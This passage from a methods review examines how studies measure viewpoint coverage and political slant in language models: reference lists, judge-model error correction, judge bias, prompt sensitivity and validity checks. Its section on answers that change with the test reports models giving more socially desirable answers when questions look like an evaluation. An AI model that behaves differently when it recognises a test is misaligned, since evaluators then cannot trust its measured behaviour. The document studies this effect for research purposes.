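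The reference also depends on who took part. Most Turkish respondents in GlobalOpinionQA thought the government should be able to prevent public calls for violent protest. If few Americans agreed, an answer that explained this view well might get no credit on OvertonBench, whose participants were all American. PluralEval's list includes only what people posted on three Reddit forums. Nie and colleagues, who also used Reddit comments, warn that the site contains a lot of noise and loosely related material.

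Even with the same people, the way researchers divide opinions into viewpoints can change which model scores better. In the town example, suppose one answer presents A (keep the voting age at 18) and B (lower it for local elections). Another presents B and C (lower it for all elections) and gives two reasons for C: 16-year-olds pay tax, and the habit of voting forms early.

| Reference list | Coverage of the answer with A and B | Coverage of the answer with B and C |
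|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| A, "lower the age" (B and C merged) | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| A, B, C because of tax, C because of habit | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| A, B (older residents only) | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The scores changed even though neither answer did. Weighting viewpoints by support removes some of this sensitivity to how the viewpoints are divided. With the original 70/20/10 split, the first answer scores 0.90 and the second 0.30, and both scores stay the same when C's 10% is divided between two reasons. However, merging B and C still raises the first answer's score to 1.00.

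The cut-off for counting a viewpoint as covered also affects how models rank. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used an average rating of 4 as their cut-off, then tried four lower ones from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64 (Kendall's τ). With eight models, this means about 5 of the 28 pairs swapped places.

### Correcting a judge model's mistakes

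A judge model can miss a viewpoint that an answer contains, or count one that the answer lacks. Suppose a model's answers contain 30% of the viewpoints on a list, and the judge is right 90% of the time, both when a viewpoint is present and when it is absent. The judge correctly counts 0.90 × 30% = 27% of the list and wrongly counts 0.10 × 70% = 7%, so the measured coverage is 34%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this error with a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

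true coverage = (observed coverage + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of present viewpoints that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of absent ones that it marks as absent. In the example, (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30.

The same judge would report a true coverage of 0.70 as 0.66. It therefore overstates low scores, understates high ones and makes models look more alike than they are.

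Researchers estimate the two error rates from human labels, so the number of labels limits the precision of the correction. If people label 50 present and 50 absent viewpoints, the corrected value of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.08, no matter how many answers the judge scores. This margin is larger than the gap between the best and worst of OvertonBench's eight models.

A single correction also fails if the judge makes more mistakes about rare viewpoints than about common ones. Suppose a list has ten of each. The judge detects 90% of the common viewpoints that are present but only 60% of the rare ones, and it wrongly accepts 10% of absent viewpoints of either kind.

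| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common viewpoints included | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Rare viewpoints included | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| True coverage | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Observed coverage | 0.34 | 0.295 |
| Coverage corrected as if sensitivity were always 90% | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The model that includes minority views still scores lower after the correction. Correcting rare and common viewpoints separately solves this. For rare viewpoints, Model 2's observed coverage is 0.25, and (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.50 gives the true coverage of 0.30. But this requires human labels for many rare viewpoints, which are the hardest to collect.

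A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology exam questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler also estimated the error rates on one model and applied them to both, which in one comparison led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In simulations, correcting with shared error rates was sometimes worse than not correcting.

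Matching viewpoints is less clear-cut than marking an exam, so the risk is probably at least as great. A lenient judge like the one Mundada and colleagues used could therefore distort a comparison between models. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of the viewpoints that are present in either model's answers, but wrongly accepts 20% of absent viewpoints from a model that writes in generalities and 10% from a more specific one. True coverage of 0.30 and 0.35 would then be measured as 0.41 and 0.38, reversing the models' ranking.

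### Do judge models have a political lean?

Judge models learn from similar text to the models they score, so they may share the bias that researchers want to measure. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tried to balance this by using three judges from different points on the political spectrum: Grok 4.1 from the right, GPT-4.1 mini from the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from near the centre. It then tested them on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control answer. The judges told the three answers apart, but they didn't place the balanced one exactly in the centre, and they strongly penalised the right-leaning one.

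The three judges still agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that judges are unbiased. However, three control answers are too few to measure the size of the lean, and the researchers used their own test to place the judges on the spectrum.

A judge might also favour its own writing. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how political neutrality varies with the language of the prompt, checked this in 16 languages. Eleven models wrote pairs of texts for and against 14 topics, and three of those models graded the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own texts as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, so the researchers chose it as their judge. This comparison rules out obvious self-preference but can't detect a bias that all three judges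 share.

Hiding the political cue from the judge is a better test for bias in its grades. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared a model's answers to the same international conflict scenario with the two countries' roles exchanged, and used Claude to grade the pairs for unequal treatment. Hiding the countries' names from the judge changed the scores only slightly, and a second judge, GLM-4.7, produced similar rankings. Agreement with human raters was reasonable. These results are good evidence that the judge's bias for or against particular countries didn't drive the result, though hiding names wouldn't remove a preference for certain arguments.

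Small errors in individual ratings can become large errors in a ranking. In OvertonBench, the judge predicted ratings slightly less accurately for members of some political parties than others, but party explained under 0.2% of the variation in its errors, and differences between the models that wrote the answers explained at most 0.3%. Yet the judge's ranking badly misplaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some findings hold when the scorer changes. Besides the OvertonBench test, in which they reworded the judge's prompt, Fu and colleagues ran a separate test that used software to check whether an answer implies each reference viewpoint. Their trained model stayed ahead when they replaced that software with two alternatives and raised the threshold for a match.

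### Answers that change with the test

The wording, language and format of a test can all change the result, as can the order of the options in surveys. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave political questionnaires to eight open models in 14 languages, using three ways of getting answers. All of these choices could move a model's apparent position. Economic positions were especially unstable because they came from only 18 questions.

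Turning off random sampling doesn't remove the effect of a prompt's wording. The model then repeats one answer, which looks precise, but a different wording might produce another answer just as reliably. A study needs to repeat each prompt to measure the randomness in the model's output, and to reword it to measure how much the result depends on the tester's choice of words.

Answers may also shift when a prompt is recognisably a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of personality survey questions given to the models. When the questions were recognisable as an evaluation, the answers moved towards socially desirable traits. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 88% of people. Llama 3's moved by 0.98, and the effect appeared in every model tested.

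In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented personas with known personality profiles, so they could separate distortion in the answers from the personality a model was meant to express. On ordinary rating scales, the answers were consistently too flattering. The distortion was much smaller when each question asked the model to choose between two equally flattering statements, and the answers still largely matched the intended profiles.

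If the same thing happens with opinions, survey answers would bunch around the most acceptable option, and researchers would overestimate how narrow the model is in ordinary use. This can't explain all the narrowing, because it also appears in metaphors, book reviews and stories, where the prompts don't resemble a questionnaire. Claims about slant that come only from surveys are more at risk. Okada and colleagues' remedy is also harder to apply to politics, where people disagree about which answers are flattering.

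### A model and the product built on it

Most of these tests send a single message, often in English, to a model with no system prompt. A person using a chatbot may have a long conversation with a product that searches the web, remembers earlier chats and follows its developer's instructions. Each of these features can change the range of views in the answers. Web passages broadened the range in Wright and colleagues' study, and a system prompt asking for many traditions broadened it in WorldView-Bench. Revealing the user's belief narrowed it in Mundada and colleagues' test. A product with memory could use that belief in every chat, even if the user doesn't repeat it.

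The product could therefore present a broader or narrower range of viewpoints than the bare model. These results come from separate tests on different models, so they can't be combined to predict what a user would see. Retrieved pages can also contain arguments, and *MillStone* (2025) notes that earlier studies of models' political and ethical stances hadn't measured the effect of arguments in the prompt.

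Studies also differ in the task they give models. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) criticises researchers for relying on abstract tests designed for people, and instead compares models' reasoning with the official explanations that accompany Romanian bills. This task is closer to work someone might give a chatbot, but the results are harder to generalise to other uses.

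### Do different methods agree?

If two methods measure the same property, they should rank models similarly. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that scores for different properties don't agree closely just because they come from the same method. To check both, researchers measure several properties, each with several methods, and compare all the correlations in a multitrait–multimethod matrix.

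The table shows invented correlations for two properties of a set of models, slant and coverage, each scored by people and by a judge model.

| Scores compared | If the measures work | If the judge's preferences drive its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Slant by people and slant by judge | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Coverage by people and coverage by judge | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Slant by judge and coverage by judge | 0.2 | 0.8 |

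In the last column, the judge's two scores mostly measure one thing, such as how much it likes the writing.

*Coordinates of Capability* (May 2026) proposes such a matrix for language models. It treats an observed score as the sum of a real property, an effect of the method, and random error. It sorts nine measures, including one of the judge itself, along three supposedly independent dimensions: instability, position, and coverage. Slant is the distance between a model's average position and a chosen reference point. Span is the greatest distance between any two of the model's outputs, after removing the most extreme 10%. Coverage is the share of contested issues on which the model can argue both sides when asked.

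The proposal contains no new scores for any model, so it can't show that the dimensions are independent. It also classifies span inconsistently, once with position and once with coverage. Its version of coverage actually tests steerability, and the hypothetical advocate from earlier would get a perfect score on it.

Slant, span and coverage are defined differently, but they can't vary independently. A model that argues only for A and C spans the town's whole range and still misses B, but a model with no span can reach only one position, so its coverage is at most 1/3. Some correlation among the three is therefore expected even if the measurements are perfect.

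Span and coverage can clearly diverge in practice. In *Argument Collapse*, Gemini's essays could be more varied than the human writers' and still miss many of the human arguments. The evidence that slant and coverage diverge is weaker, because the OvertonBench correlation that *Coordinates of Capability* presents as proof comes from only seven models.

Tests of whether different measures of political bias agree give mixed results. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) scored eleven models on political questions from the World Values Survey, in 30 wordings, and compared the results with the Political Compass Test. The post-trained models leaned considerably to the left on the survey questions, but the compass test exaggerated the bias of some models, so it is easier to establish that models lean left than how far.

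*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in other tasks. The correlations were weak and sometimes negative, although such tests do predict behaviour in people. The behavioural tasks may be at fault as well as the questionnaires. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that researchers often haven't checked whether their behavioural tasks measure the intended trait, and that some closely resemble questionnaires.

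*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* reports that Rozado (2025) combined four methods into one ranking of political bias. Averaging reduces random error if the methods measure the same thing. If they don't, the result depends on how many methods of each kind it includes, much as coverage depends on how the viewpoints are divided.

### Proportion, equal space or accuracy

Each score assumes a target for how much diversity a model should have, and even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether that target is right. Changing the target can change the ranking. In OvertonBench, DeepSeek R1 ranked second of eight when all viewpoints counted equally and seventh when the researchers weighted them by support, though neither score differed significantly from the average.

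Suppose the town's newspaper wants a 600-word overview of the voting-age debate. Under proportional representation, A would get 420 words, B 120 and C 60. Readers would learn how opinion in the town is divided, and nobody could gain space by splitting a view into variants. Skobelev and colleagues used this kind of target when they trained models to match survey answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider weighting by support more practical when there are many rare viewpoints. But 60 words may be too few to explain C properly, and a view's popularity doesn't affect the quality of its arguments.

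With equal space, each position would get 200 words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues weight every viewpoint equally in their main score because this follows the original definition of Overton pluralism most closely. Meta's stated aim that Llama 4 should "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" is a two-sided version of the same rule. The best argument for equal space is that someone deciding what to think needs reasons more than a count of how many people hold each view. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence. If C's supporters presented their two reasons as separate positions, they would get half the newspaper's overview.

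An accuracy-first approach would require checking the claims before dividing the overview's space. If C's supporters falsely claimed that turnout had risen everywhere the voting age was lowered, the overview would have to correct the claim, however many residents believed it. Sorensen and colleagues accept a limited version of this approach when they exclude questions with established answers from the Overton window. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* makes the related argument that much of the variety lost in post-training was irrelevant or unhelpful, but it doesn't argue that accuracy should override representation.

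Accuracy should come first for factual claims, since neither popularity nor balance is a reason to mislead a reader. But accuracy can't settle whether 16-year-olds deserve a say in how their taxes are spent. There, developers still have to choose between giving views space in proportion to their popularity and giving them equal space. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, matching the population and helping the worst-served group can each justify different weights.
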